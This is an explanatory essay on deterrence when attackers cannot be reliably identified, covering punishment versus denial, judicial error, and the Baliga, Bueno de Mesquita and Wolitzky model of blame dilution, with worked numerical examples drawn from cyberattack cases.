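# Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain: theory, evidence and AI restraint

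## What deterrence requires, and what an unknown culprit changes

Deterrence means discouraging an actor from doing something by convincing it beforehand that the act will not be worth it. States use it against invasion and nuclear attack, courts and police against crime, and regulators against pollution. In each case, the defender is the party that a violation would harm, and the suspects are the one or more parties able to commit it. Much of the theory grew out of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had a fair idea of who would attack them. Later work, much of it a response to cyberattacks, deals with defenders who cannot be sure who harmed them. The judgment about who did it is called attribution.

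The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the two broad ways to deter their usual names in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment threatens to penalize the violator afterward, while deterrence by denial makes the violation fail or gain little. A prison sentence deters burglars by punishment, which works only if the police can find the right person. A good safe deters them by denial, so it works even against a burglar nobody ever identifies.

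Early theorists worried mainly about whether threats of punishment were credible. Once the damage is done, striking back may harm the defender and achieve nothing, so an attacker may not believe the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 why a defender can gain from commitment, which means binding itself in advance to carry out the threat. An unknown culprit creates a separate problem, because a defender may be willing to strike back but not know whom to strike. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, isolate this problem by assuming that the defender would always retaliate if it knew who was guilty.

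### The return address

Lynn (2010) wrote in *Defending a New Domain*, while he was US Deputy Secretary of Defense, that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. The field still uses this image. Satellites and radar can track a ballistic missile from its launch, and few states own such missiles. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, write that attribution of a massive nuclear strike is easy and reliable. They add that Soviet tests had left no doubt that the Soviet Union could destroy an American city.

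Lynn's case began in 2008, when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Code from a foreign intelligence agency then spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified networks. Forensic work after such an intrusion can take months and may never identify the attacker. Attackers often work through hijacked servers in neutral countries. A culprit such as a terrorist group may also have no assets worth striking in retaliation. Digital evidence is also unusually easy to fake. Edwards and colleagues point out that anyone with access can copy, alter, create or delete a digital record, which is not true of the physical traces of a nuclear or biological attack.

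Lynn concluded that the United States would have to rely more on denial than on retaliation. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) lists four mechanisms of deterrence: punishment, denial, norms, and entanglement, where an attack would also hurt the attacker's own interests. It argues that attribution problems seriously hinder only punishment.

### The basic condition

How much weaker does punishment become? Suppose a violation would bring a suspect a gain *g*, and punishment would cost it *F*. Write *p*(guilty) for its chance of punishment if it commits the violation and *p*(innocent) for its chance of punishment if it does not. Violating is then worth *g* − *p*(guilty) × *F* on average. Refraining is worth −*p*(innocent) × *F*, which is below zero, because a defender that makes mistakes sometimes punishes suspects who did nothing. The suspect refrains when

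*g* < *F* × [*p*(guilty) − *p*(innocent)].

Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, presents this as the common framework of economic models of crime with judicial error, all of which descend from Gary Becker's 1968 work. Baliga and colleagues derive the same kind of cutoff for states, with an attacker weighing its gain against how much the attack would raise its risk of retaliation.

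Suppose the penalty is 100, and a suspect has a 60% chance of being punished if guilty and a 10% chance if innocent. Violating brings an expected penalty of 60, but complying still brings one of 10, so the effective threat is 50. A suspect that would gain 55 from violating expects 55 − 60 = −5 if it violates and −10 if it complies, so it violates. If the gain were 45, it would expect −15 from violating and would comply.

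A bigger penalty increases the effective threat only if a suspect is more likely to be punished when guilty than when innocent. If the defender punishes a suspect with 40% probability whatever the suspect does, the effective threat is zero whether the penalty is 100 or 10,000. A defender can also weaken its threat by punishing more often. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the defender lowers its standard of evidence, which raises the chance of punishment from 60% to 80% for the guilty and from 10% to 50% for the innocent. The effective threat then drops from 50 to 30.

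### Does punishing the innocent really weaken deterrence?

The economist Ivan Png showed in 1986 that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, and that a small increase in the probability of either error has the same effect. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) illustrates this with a $50 fine. If courts convict half of the guilty and none of the innocent, committing the crime raises a person's expected fine by $25. If courts also convict 10% of the innocent, the increase is only $20, because an innocent person already faces an expected fine of $5. Anyone who would gain between $20 and $25 from the crime now has reason to commit it.

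This argument has some experimental support. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) ran two laboratory studies in which participants chose whether to steal from one another, and varied the probabilities of punishing the innocent and of failing to punish the guilty. Both errors weakened deterrence substantially, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected utility gain from stealing constant. This fits ordinary risk aversion, since a fine hurts more when the person fined has no stolen money to pay it from. Petty theft in a laboratory is very different from a defence ministry's decisions, so the results support the logic but not any particular number.

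Henrik Lando objected in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2006) that Png's argument applies to mistakes about the act but not to mistakes about identity. Lando's 2004 working paper of the same title uses speeding to show the difference. If the speed detector is inaccurate, a driver who kept to the limit may be fined, so there is less reason to keep to it. If the camera misreads number plates, a driver may be fined for somebody else's speeding, but that risk is the same whether or not the driver speeds too, so it doesn't weaken the reason to keep to the limit.

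This does not change the basic condition. Lando claims that mistaken identity raises both chances by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, too, a suspect's decision whether to attack cannot change the risk that the defender will blame the suspect for a rival's attack.

Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that Lando leaves out the guilty person, who goes free whenever a court convicts someone else for a real crime. In their example, a 10% risk of conviction through mistaken identity, for guilty and innocent alike, has to come with a rise in wrongful acquittals from 50% to 60%. A guilty person then faces a 40% chance of correct conviction plus the 10%, and an innocent person faces the 10%, so the threat is back at $20. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, still found no consensus among economists on the question.

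For a defender facing a handful of suspect states, the reply looks stronger than the objection. Lando accepts that mistaken identity can weaken deterrence indirectly, but expects the effect to be small because so many people share the risk. His example is a mugger who lets a victim pass and is then blamed when someone else robs him. With ten other possible suspects, a 50% chance that someone else strikes and a 10% chance of a wrongful conviction, the mugger's risk is about half a percent. Suppose instead that two states know of the same software flaw, which the defender will repair after the first attack. If one holds back, there is a 50% chance that the other strikes, and if the defender then blames the wrong state 30% of the time, the state that held back has a 15% risk of being wrongly blamed. That risk is a real reason not to hold back, and it arises only because there are so few suspects.

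One partial remedy is to punish lightly when the evidence is thin. Sarel found that American defendants whom courts later exonerated had received lower sentences than other convicted defendants, which suggests that judges already do something like this. If innocent suspects in the earlier example faced a penalty of 50 and guilty ones still faced 100, the effective threat would be 60 − 5 = 55. The gain shrinks if the guilty also leave thin evidence, as a competent attacker will try to do.

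### Three ways to get it wrong

Defenders against covert attack often do not know that an attack has taken place, whereas courts mostly know that a crime has. Baliga and colleagues therefore divide attribution failures into three errors, each with a documented case.

A detection failure is a violation that the defender does not notice. While it lasts, the guilty party has no chance of being punished. The Stuxnet worm, malicious software aimed at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, made centrifuges malfunction over more than a year. Iranian officials saw the damage but blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by insiders. European security researchers eventually found the worm, which had spread to computers around the world.

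In a misidentification, the defender notices the violation but the evidence points to the wrong suspect. Baliga and colleagues cite Guccifer 2.0, the supposed lone Romanian hacker who claimed the 2016 theft of files from the US Democratic National Committee. American authorities determined that Russian security agencies had stolen the files and invented the persona as cover. But the persona appeared only after investigators had publicly blamed Russia, so this was more an attempt at misidentification than a success. A clearer case dates from 1998, when intruders took sensitive data from US military networks while Washington was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and an investigation called Solar Sunrise at first attributed them to Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers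 in San Francisco and Israel.

A false alarm is a perceived violation when none occurred. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. In fact, the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian intrusion as a security test. If Washington had retaliated, it would have punished Russia for doing nothing. False alarms therefore directly raise an innocent suspect's chance of punishment, as Png described, and Lando's objection does not apply to them.

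### How evidence turns into suspicion

The defender uses the evidence to form a suspicion, the probability it assigns to a suspect's guilt, and then decides whether to punish. The evidence, or signal, might include which systems the attacker chose, where the servers were, and the language and style of the code. The same signal can justify very different levels of suspicion, depending on what the defender expected beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the signal with those expectations. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds of one explanation over another before the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

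Suppose only A or B could have carried out an attack, and the evidence is three times as likely if A did it as if B did. Starting from even odds, the evidence makes it 3 to 1 that A did it, a suspicion of 75%. If A commits 80% of such attacks, the starting odds are 4 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to 12 to 1, a suspicion of 92%. If the evidence is instead three times as likely if B did it, the odds on A fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, a suspicion of 57%. A defender who reasons correctly will therefore still think A is the more likely culprit, even though the forensic evidence favours B.

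Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, the defender retaliates when the benefit of hitting a suspect exceeds the harm of hitting an innocent one multiplied by the probability that the suspect is innocent. If the benefit is a fifth of that harm, the defender retaliates only when its suspicion is above 80%. It would leave A alone at 75% but retaliate at 92%, even though the forensic evidence is identical. Their full formula also includes the possibility that nobody attacked, which lowers every suspect's probability of guilt.

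The weak point in such calculations is the input. Nobody can look up how much more likely a Russian-language comment is to appear in code written by a Russian, since an impostor could have typed the same comment. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, are wary of formal treatments of cyber security for this reason, and warn that abstraction can hide a lack of insight. The arithmetic still shows which way suspicion should move and roughly how far prior expectations can shift it.

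### A matter of degree, and of politics

Rid and Buchanan object mainly to treating attribution as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They describe a process with three layers. At the technical layer, investigators ask how the intruder got in. At the operational layer, they ask what kind of attack and attacker this was, and at the strategic layer, who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the first layer to the last, because log files can show how an intrusion worked but not the motive behind it. In the 2007 attack on Estonia's internet infrastructure, according to Edwards and colleagues, Russia was initially blamed and denied responsibility, and the person eventually fined was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. Even tracing the attack to a particular building would not have established whether the people inside were acting for a government.

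Defenders also choose how much effort to put into an investigation. Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it", and the effort depends largely on the damage. A company may simply ignore an intrusion that seems to have done no harm. Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that the frequent failure of deterrence against minor attacks is little evidence that it would fail against major ones, since a defender will spend far more to identify and punish an attacker who hits something it really values. Herbert Lin points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that an attacker cannot be sure of staying hidden. Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of its chances, regardless of what the defender actually knows.

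Politics can also stop a defender from using what it knows. Syria did not at first acknowledge the Israeli strike that destroyed a nuclear facility under construction there, and Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare-earth exports to force the release of a fishing captain. Edwards and colleagues attribute both silences to the lack of a good response, since a victim that makes an accusation and can't follow it up looks weak. In the basic condition, then, the guilty suspect's 60% is the product of two probabilities. It could combine an 80% chance that the defender identifies the culprit with a 75% chance that it is then willing to act, and better forensics can raise only the first.

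Baliga and colleagues think this account still omits the conduct of the other suspects. The defender's prior expectations about A depend on how often B and C attack, so the defender can become more or less suspicious of A even if A's behavior doesn't change.

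## How one actor's violations make others bolder

When one suspect attacks more often, the defender has more reason to blame it for the next attack and less reason to blame anyone else. This drop in suspicion of the others, called blame dilution, makes it safer for them to attack. Baliga and colleagues designed their model to study the consequences. The suspects in the model never cooperate and do not care what happens to one another, but each one's conduct affects the others by changing whom the defender blames. The model's main application is cyberattacks, but the same problem arises when any of several insurgent groups could have planted a bomb, or any of several factories could have polluted a river.

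### The model, step by step

The game has one defender and *n* suspects. With probability γ, one suspect gets an opportunity to attack, and each suspect is equally likely to get it. Otherwise, no one does. A suspect with an opportunity knows what it would gain and decides whether to attack. The defender then receives a signal, without seeing who had the opportunity, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

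An attack by suspect *i* produces signal *s* with probability πᵢ(s), and *s* appears with probability π₀(s) when nobody attacks. One signal means business as usual, and the defender never retaliates after it. Every other signal is at least as likely after an attack by any suspect as after no attack. These probabilities cover all the attribution errors. For example, false alarms can happen if π₀(s) is above zero for an alarming signal.

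Suspect *i* gains xᵢ from an attack and loses 1 from retaliation, so a gain of 0.4 is 40% of the loss from retaliation. China, for example, used cyber espionage to get plans for the F-35 fighter from an American contractor, which helped it build a similar aircraft quickly and cheaply. The gain varies, and only the suspect knows its size. A suspect counts as more aggressive if its gains tend to be larger relative to its loss from retaliation. North Korea may be more aggressive online than the United States simply because it has no large technology sector to retaliate against.

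The defender loses *K* when someone attacks it. It gains yᵢ from retaliating against a guilty suspect, but retaliating against an innocent one yields yᵢ − 1, which is always a loss. *K* is larger than yᵢ, so the defender would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and avenge it.

Let pᵢ be the probability that suspect *i* attacks if it gets an opportunity. The defender's suspicion of *i* after signal *s* is then

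βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) / [n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(s) − π₀(s))],

where Σⱼ means adding up over all the suspects. This is Bayes' rule again. The top of the fraction measures how often *i* attacks and produces this signal, and the bottom measures how often the signal appears for any reason, including a false alarm. The other suspects' attack rates appear only in the bottom, so when they go up, suspicion of *i* goes down.

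The defender retaliates against *i* when yᵢ exceeds 1 − βᵢ(s), the probability that *i* is innocent. If yᵢ is 0.4, the defender retaliates only when it thinks *i* is more than 60% likely to be guilty. A defender whose yᵢ is always below one half never punishes two suspects for the same attack, because it can't think both of them more than 50% likely to be guilty.

Finally, write rᵢ(s) for the probability of retaliation against *i* after signal *s*. The suspect attacks when

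xᵢ > Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] rᵢ(s).

The right-hand side adds up, over all signals, how much an attack raises the suspect's risk of retaliation. This is the basic condition for deterrence with the penalty set to 1. In equilibrium, the defender expects the attack rates that its own retaliation produces, so nobody has a reason to act differently.

### An example with two suspects

Suppose A and B are equally likely to get an opportunity, the defender notices every attack, and there are no false alarms. The evidence points to the right suspect 70% of the time, and the defender retaliates when its suspicion is above 60%. If each suspect attacks at 20% of its opportunities, evidence against B produces a suspicion of

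(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.20 = 70%.

The defender retaliates, so an attack exposes B to a 70% risk of punishment. Now suppose A starts attacking at 60% of its opportunities. The same evidence against B produces a suspicion of

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.32 = 44%.

That is too low for retaliation, so B's risk has fallen from 70% to zero without any change in B's behavior or in the evidence. B now has more reason to attack, but attacking more often also makes it look more suspicious. If A stays at 60%, evidence against B is again enough for retaliation once B attacks at more than about 39% of its opportunities.

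A fixed threshold makes B's risk jump. In the model, the defender's benefit from retaliating varies, so the chance of retaliation rises smoothly with suspicion, and the effects run in both directions. Suppose the defender retaliates with a probability equal to its suspicion, so that a suspicion of 70% brings a 70% chance of retaliation. Suppose also that each suspect's gain is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each suspect then faces a risk of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it attacks, so it attacks whenever it would gain more than 0.58, which is 42% of the time. Now suppose all of A's possible gains rise by 0.5 while B's stay the same.

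| | A attacks if its gain exceeds | A's attack rate | B attacks if its gain exceeds | B's attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.58 | 42% | 0.58 | 42% |
| A's gains rise, B does not react | 0.71 | 79% | 0.58 | 42% |
| A's gains rise, B reacts (equilibrium) | 0.67 | 83% | 0.48 | 52% |

A's attacks make B look less guilty, so B attacks more. B's extra attacks then take some of the blame off A, whose attack rate rises from 79% to 83%. Economists call this strategic complementarity. In most models that have it, the actors affect one another's payoffs directly, but here it comes entirely from the defender's reasoning about who attacked.

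Baliga and colleagues prove in general that if one suspect becomes more aggressive, no suspect attacks less in the new equilibrium, and the total probability of an attack goes up. They also prove that if the defender becomes more willing to retaliate, no suspect attacks more. The proof doesn't establish how large these effects are. In the example, B changes its mind only about attacks that would bring it between 0.48 and 0.58, so a suspect whose opportunities are nearly all trivial or nearly all irresistible would hardly react.

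Blame dilution could raise or lower B's total risk of retaliation. The defender is less likely to blame B for any given attack, but there are more attacks for which it might blame B by mistake. But only the part of the risk that comes from B's own attacks affects its decision whether to attack.

### The gap between aggressive and mild suspects

In equilibrium, A attacks more often than B, by 31 percentage points. If both had kept attacking whenever they gained more than 0.58, A would attack 92% of the time and B 42%, a gap of 50 points. The equilibrium gap is smaller because A is the usual suspect and faces more retaliation, so it passes up smaller gains that B can safely take.

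Baliga and colleagues prove that this narrowing happens whenever the evidence is equally good against every suspect. Otherwise it may not happen, because an aggressive suspect whose attacks are very hard to trace may have less to fear than a mild one whose attacks are easy to trace.

A defender therefore can't ignore its milder adversaries. If it assumed A was behind everything, B could attack with impunity. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy proposed focusing on China and Russia in particular. Baliga and colleagues argue that focusing only on them would encourage other actors to attack, and that those attacks would give China and Russia more cover. The usual advice to work out separately what deters each adversary has the same weakness, because what deters China depends partly on what Iran is doing.

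### Why this is not a crime wave

The model always has exactly one equilibrium, even though each suspect's attacks encourage the others. There is never one stable outcome in which everyone attacks because everyone else does and another in which everyone holds back. This is because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others. If A and B both raise their attack rates from 20% to 40%, evidence against B still produces a suspicion of 70%, so neither has gained any cover.

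When false alarms are possible, a general rise in attacks even makes every actor more suspect. Suppose somebody always has an opportunity to attack, and that when nobody does, there is a 5% chance of false evidence against A and the same chance for B. If both attack at 20% of their opportunities, evidence against B puts suspicion of B at 50%. If both attack at 40%, suspicion rises to 61%, because the evidence is less likely to be a false alarm.

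The proof uses the same idea. Suppose there were two equilibria, and pick the suspect whose attack rate is higher in the second one by the largest proportion. Relative to everyone else, this suspect attacks more in the second equilibrium, so the defender suspects it more after every signal and retaliates against it more. But then it should attack less in the second equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

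Economists have long had models in which crime encourages more crime, and these models produce several equilibria. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) studies two people and an authority that has the staff to investigate only one of them and picks whoever looks more suspicious. In an example where the penalty is 100, a lone offender has a 90% chance of being investigated, but if both people offend, each has a 50% chance. Someone who would gain 70 from the crime stays honest if the other person is honest, since 70 − 90 = −20, but offends if the other offends, since 70 − 50 = 20. If both people would gain the same amount, and it is between 50 and 90, then both staying honest and both offending are stable outcomes.

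In *Crime Waves and Revolutions*, Tabarrok (1997) applies this logic to riots, strikes and revolutions, where each participant's risk of punishment falls as the crowd grows. The police run short of officers, so the risk depends on the total number of offences. The defender in the 2020 model has no such limit and can punish anyone it finds suspicious enough.

If there are two stable outcomes, a temporary crackdown could move a city from the high-crime one to the low-crime one, and crime might stay low after the extra police leave. If there is only one, attack rates should return to their earlier level afterwards unless something lasting has changed, such as the gains from attacking or the quality of the evidence. Bond and Hagerty also find that the best penalties depend on which equilibrium a society is in. During a crime wave, punishing moderate crimes less than severe ones draws some offenders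 away from the worst acts. When crime is low, the same leniency may only tempt people who would otherwise have obeyed the law.

Real defenders probably face both problems. Investigators have limited time, and governments are only willing to confront so many states at once. A surge of attacks could overstretch the defender as well as dilute blame, and the guarantee of a single equilibrium might no longer hold.

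### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model assumes that at most one suspect can attack at a time. Baliga and colleagues justify this by supposing that opportunities to attack arise at random moments, so two almost never coincide. They add that the model still works with simultaneous attacks if the gains and losses from each are separate and the evidence about one attack is independent of the evidence about another. The earlier example of two states, A and B, that know of the same software flaw does not meet these conditions. The more often A attacks, the less B gains by holding back, so dropping the assumption would probably make the complementarity stronger in this case.

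Assuming that suspects do not affect one another directly could bias the result the other way. Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das (2026), in *To catch a thief*, model criminals who choose where to offend. Each area has a fixed amount worth stealing, so every additional thief leaves less for the rest. Something similar happens when two groups try to extort the same company, or when the first attack leads the defender to fix a flaw that a second attacker was planning to use. More attacks by A would then make B less likely to be blamed, but would also reduce what B could gain by attacking. If the second effect is larger, A's aggression would lead B to attack less. This matters less for espionage, because copying a file leaves it in place for the next spy.

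The game also lasts only one round, so it can represent a long series of attacks only if nobody's behavior depends on what happened earlier. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023) shows how much history can matter in a repeated conflict between two parties that would both prefer peace. If one side mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one and the other side doesn't know about the mistake, a long spell of fighting can follow. Such conflict can remain fairly likely even when the chance of any one misperception is close to zero. This result comes from a different game, in which both sides can start a fight, but it is a reason not to assume that rare errors do little harm over time.

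Repeated rounds could also worsen blame dilution. In the one-round model, the defender knows how often each suspect tends to attack. A real defender has to estimate this from past cases, some of which it got wrong. If it blames A for one of B's attacks, it will suspect A more the next time, and B will be more likely to escape blame.

In the model, both sides also know exactly how good the evidence is. Baliga and colleagues note that an improvement the attackers don't know about can only help the defender, and they expect their results to hold if attackers have a rough idea of the defender's abilities. They do not consider a defender that misjudges its own error rates. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, relax a related assumption by letting the defender send messages about how strongly it can retaliate. They find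 that vague or noisy messages can sometimes leave the defender better off. But their model has only one attacker, so no one else's conduct can draw suspicion away from it.

Blame dilution also depends on the defender weighing the evidence against suspects' past behavior, and on suspects expecting it to do so. If the defender punished based on forensic evidence alone, B would still face a 70% risk in the first example however often A attacked. If the defender could commit to a retaliation rule in advance, the complementarity would hold only in part.

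### When the defender does not know who the suspects are

In the model, the defender has a complete list of suspects, but real defenders often don't. The Solar Sunrise investigators, for example, suspected Iraq, but the attackers were teenagers.

Adding suspects does not in itself reduce the suspicion of B when the evidence points to B. Suppose there are ten suspects instead of two, all attacking equally often, and the evidence still points to the right one 70% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine, evidence against B still makes the suspicion of B 70%. That suspicion depends on how much of the misleading evidence points to B.

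In the earlier example, A and B each attack at 20% of their opportunities. Suppose an unlisted actor C has as many opportunities and attacks just as often, and half of its attacks produce evidence against B. The probability that B is guilty after such evidence is then 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.06 + 0.10), or 47%. A defender that suspects C exists will hold back, which makes attacking safer for B. A defender that has never thought of C will retaliate because it believes the probability is 70%, and it will be wrong more than half the time.

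Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, lists the 2020 model among those that assume the set of actors is known, and studies a related choice without that assumption. An actor has found a possible enemy and can strike it, cooperate with it or do neither, while others it has not noticed may attack or help. Dam proves that the best choice without outside intervention is guaranteed to stay best, whatever else the actor believes, only if the probability of intervention is below a threshold. When unseen actors could respond quickly, that threshold is always below one half. In one example, an actor that strikes a known aggressor survives for an expected 2.63 periods out of three, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance of outside intervention is at most about 45%. When the future is 200 periods long instead of two, the threshold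 falls to about 4%.

These numbers come from a setting where the unseen actors might do almost anything and where survival is all that matters. A government usually has some idea of what an unknown hacker would do, so it can be less cautious. Dam also points to Poisson and random-player games, in which the number of players is random. These look like a natural way to extend the 2020 model, since the defender could then suspect "somebody not on the list" as well as A and B.

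### Has anyone tested it?

There seems to be no laboratory test of blame dilution. In the closest experiment (Abbink 2019), paired participants could buy weapons and use them to destroy nearly all of each other's earnings. A balance of power helped keep the peace, and deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's stockpiles. But each player had only one possible attacker, so players always knew whom to blame. A test would need at least two potential attackers and a defender with unreliable evidence. The experimenter would raise one attacker's reward and check whether the other attacked more.

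Crime-wave models are further along than models of covert attacks. Fu and Wolpin estimated one with multiple equilibria on data from American metropolitan areas, and used it to study how federal money for police would affect crime. Doing the same for covert attacks would be much harder, because the data would have to include unnoticed attacks and unidentified culprits.

The support from real cases is so far indirect. Baliga and colleagues cite Russian operations disguised as North Korean or Iranian ones. These operations show that attackers care about who looks guilty, but they do not show that Russia attacked more often because North Korea or Iran had become more active.

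## When better evidence strengthens deterrence and when it weakens it

Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in evidence strengthen deterrence but others do not. Governments usually assume that better attribution means better deterrence. In 2012, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them and hold them accountable, and the Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy treated attribution as essential to deterrence.

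Their test holds every suspect's attack rate fixed and measures how the new evidence changes the extra risk of retaliation each suspect faces if it attacks. If that extra risk doesn't fall for any suspect, no suspect attacks more in the new equilibrium. Blame dilution even helps the defender here, because a suspect that attacks less gives the others less cover.

### Four improvements that always help

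Noticing more attacks strengthens deterrence if it is clear who carried out the newly noticed ones. Suppose American cyberattacks had a feature that no other country's had, and Iran, which was slow to notice Stuxnet, learned to look for that feature. Attacking Iran would become riskier for the United States. The risk to other countries wouldn't change directly, because Iran would never punish them on that evidence. But once the United States attacked less, Iran would have more reason to suspect its other adversaries when an attack's source was unclear.

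A defender can also gain by missing attacks that it would otherwise blame on the wrong suspect. In the Solar Sunrise case, intrusions by teenage hackers looked Iraqi. Suppose Iraq and independent hackers attack equally often, and evidence against Iraq appears after 70% of Iraqi attacks and 30% of the hackers' attacks. When that evidence appears, Iraq is 70% likely to be guilty, so a defender that must be 75% sure before retaliating does nothing. If the defender's systems missed the misleading 30%, the same evidence could only follow an Iraqi attack, and the defender would retaliate. The hackers would be no bolder, since they went unpunished for those attacks anyway. The defender can't get this benefit by ignoring the misleading attacks, because it can't tell which ones they are.

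Cutting false alarms makes the defender more willing to act on an alarm and increases how much an attack raises the chance of one. Suppose a suspect attacks at half of its opportunities, and an alarm sounds after 80% of attacks and 20% of the time when there is no attack. After an alarm, there is an 80% chance that the suspect attacked, and attacking raises the chance of an alarm by 60 percentage points. If the false alarm rate drops to 10%, the chance that the suspect attacked rises to 89% after an alarm, and attacking raises the chance of an alarm by 70 points.

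Better detection also helps if identification stays as accurate. Suppose the evidence points to the right suspect in 70% of the attacks the defender notices. If the defender goes from noticing half of all attacks to noticing 80%, the chance that it notices an attack and has evidence against the right suspect rises from 35% to 56%. Suspicion doesn't fall, because the evidence from the additional attacks is no more misleading than the rest. Baliga and colleagues show that suspicion in this case depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, so doubling the detection rate raises suspicion as much as halving the false alarm rate.

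### When Iran detects more Israeli attacks

Better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects. In each round, there is a one-third chance that only Israel can attack, a one-third chance that only Saudi Arabia can, and a one-third chance that neither can. Iran retaliates against a suspect if it is more than 75% sure that the suspect attacked, and the suspect then loses 1. Israel's gain from attacking is 1 with 80% probability and 0.5 otherwise. Saudi Arabia's is 1 or 0.25 with equal probability. There are no false alarms.

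At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect all of them, but the newly detected ones look Saudi.

| Attack by | Iran notices nothing | Evidence points to Israel | Evidence points to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

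Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Evidence against Israel therefore produces a suspicion of

(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 76%.

Evidence against Saudi Arabia is conclusive, because only Saudi attacks produce it. Iran retaliates in both cases, so an attack carries a 67% risk of retaliation for Israel and a 33% risk for Saudi Arabia. Those risks deter Israel from attacks worth 0.5 and Saudi Arabia from attacks worth 0.25.

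After the improvement, evidence against Saudi Arabia could come from either country. At the old attack rates, it makes Saudi guilt only

(0.5 × 1/3) / (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/3) = 38%

likely, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. The extra Saudi attacks weaken the evidence against Israel, even though Israeli attacks produce that evidence exactly as often as before:

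(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) = 62%.

Iran therefore stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity. Their attack rates rise from 80% and 50% to 100% each, and the chance of an attack in a given round rises from 43% to 67%.

One reason deterrence collapses completely is that Iran was barely willing to retaliate against Israel before. Its suspicion was 76%, just above the threshold of 75%. If the threshold were 60%, Saudi Arabia would still attack at every opportunity, but a suspicion of 62% would be enough for Iran to keep retaliating against Israel. Israel's attack rate would stay at 80%.

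### When proof makes other evidence weaker

New evidence can do harm even if it is never misleading. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States faces one suspect, North Korea, which can always attack and would gain a third as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation. Evidence of an attack from North Korean servers appears after 75% of real attacks, and 25% of the time when there is no attack. The United States retaliates if it thinks the probability that North Korea attacked is above 50%, and is indifferent at exactly 50%.

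If North Korea always attacked, the United States would always retaliate, and attacking wouldn't be worth it. If North Korea never attacked, all the evidence would be false alarms, the United States would ignore it, and attacking would be safe. So in equilibrium each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. If North Korea attacks with probability *p*, the server evidence produces a suspicion of

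0.75*p* / [0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)],

which is 50% when *p* is one quarter. An attack raises the chance of server evidence by 50 percentage points. The United States therefore has to retaliate after two-thirds of such evidence to make the extra risk equal to North Korea's gain of one third.

Now suppose American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of all attacks. These attacks used to produce only server evidence. The snippet proves guilt, but server evidence without it becomes less convincing, since a real attack might well have contained it. Suspicion after server evidence alone is now

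0.5*p* / [0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)].

At the old attack rate, suspicion is only 40%, which is too low for retaliation. The snippet can't deter North Korea by itself, because it creates only a 25% risk of retaliation and an attack is worth a 33% risk. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until *p* reaches one third and suspicion is back at 50%. The United States now retaliates only a third of the time when it finds server evidence.

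The new evidence leaves the United States worse off, even though it is strictly better by the usual standard, which the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951, since the United States could recreate the old evidence by ignoring the snippet. The United States can now retaliate with certainty in one round out of 12, a gain of 1/24 in the model's units. But the extra attacks add *K*/12 in damage, where *K* is the damage from one attack. The loss exceeds the gain whenever *K* is above one half, which is already an assumption in this case.

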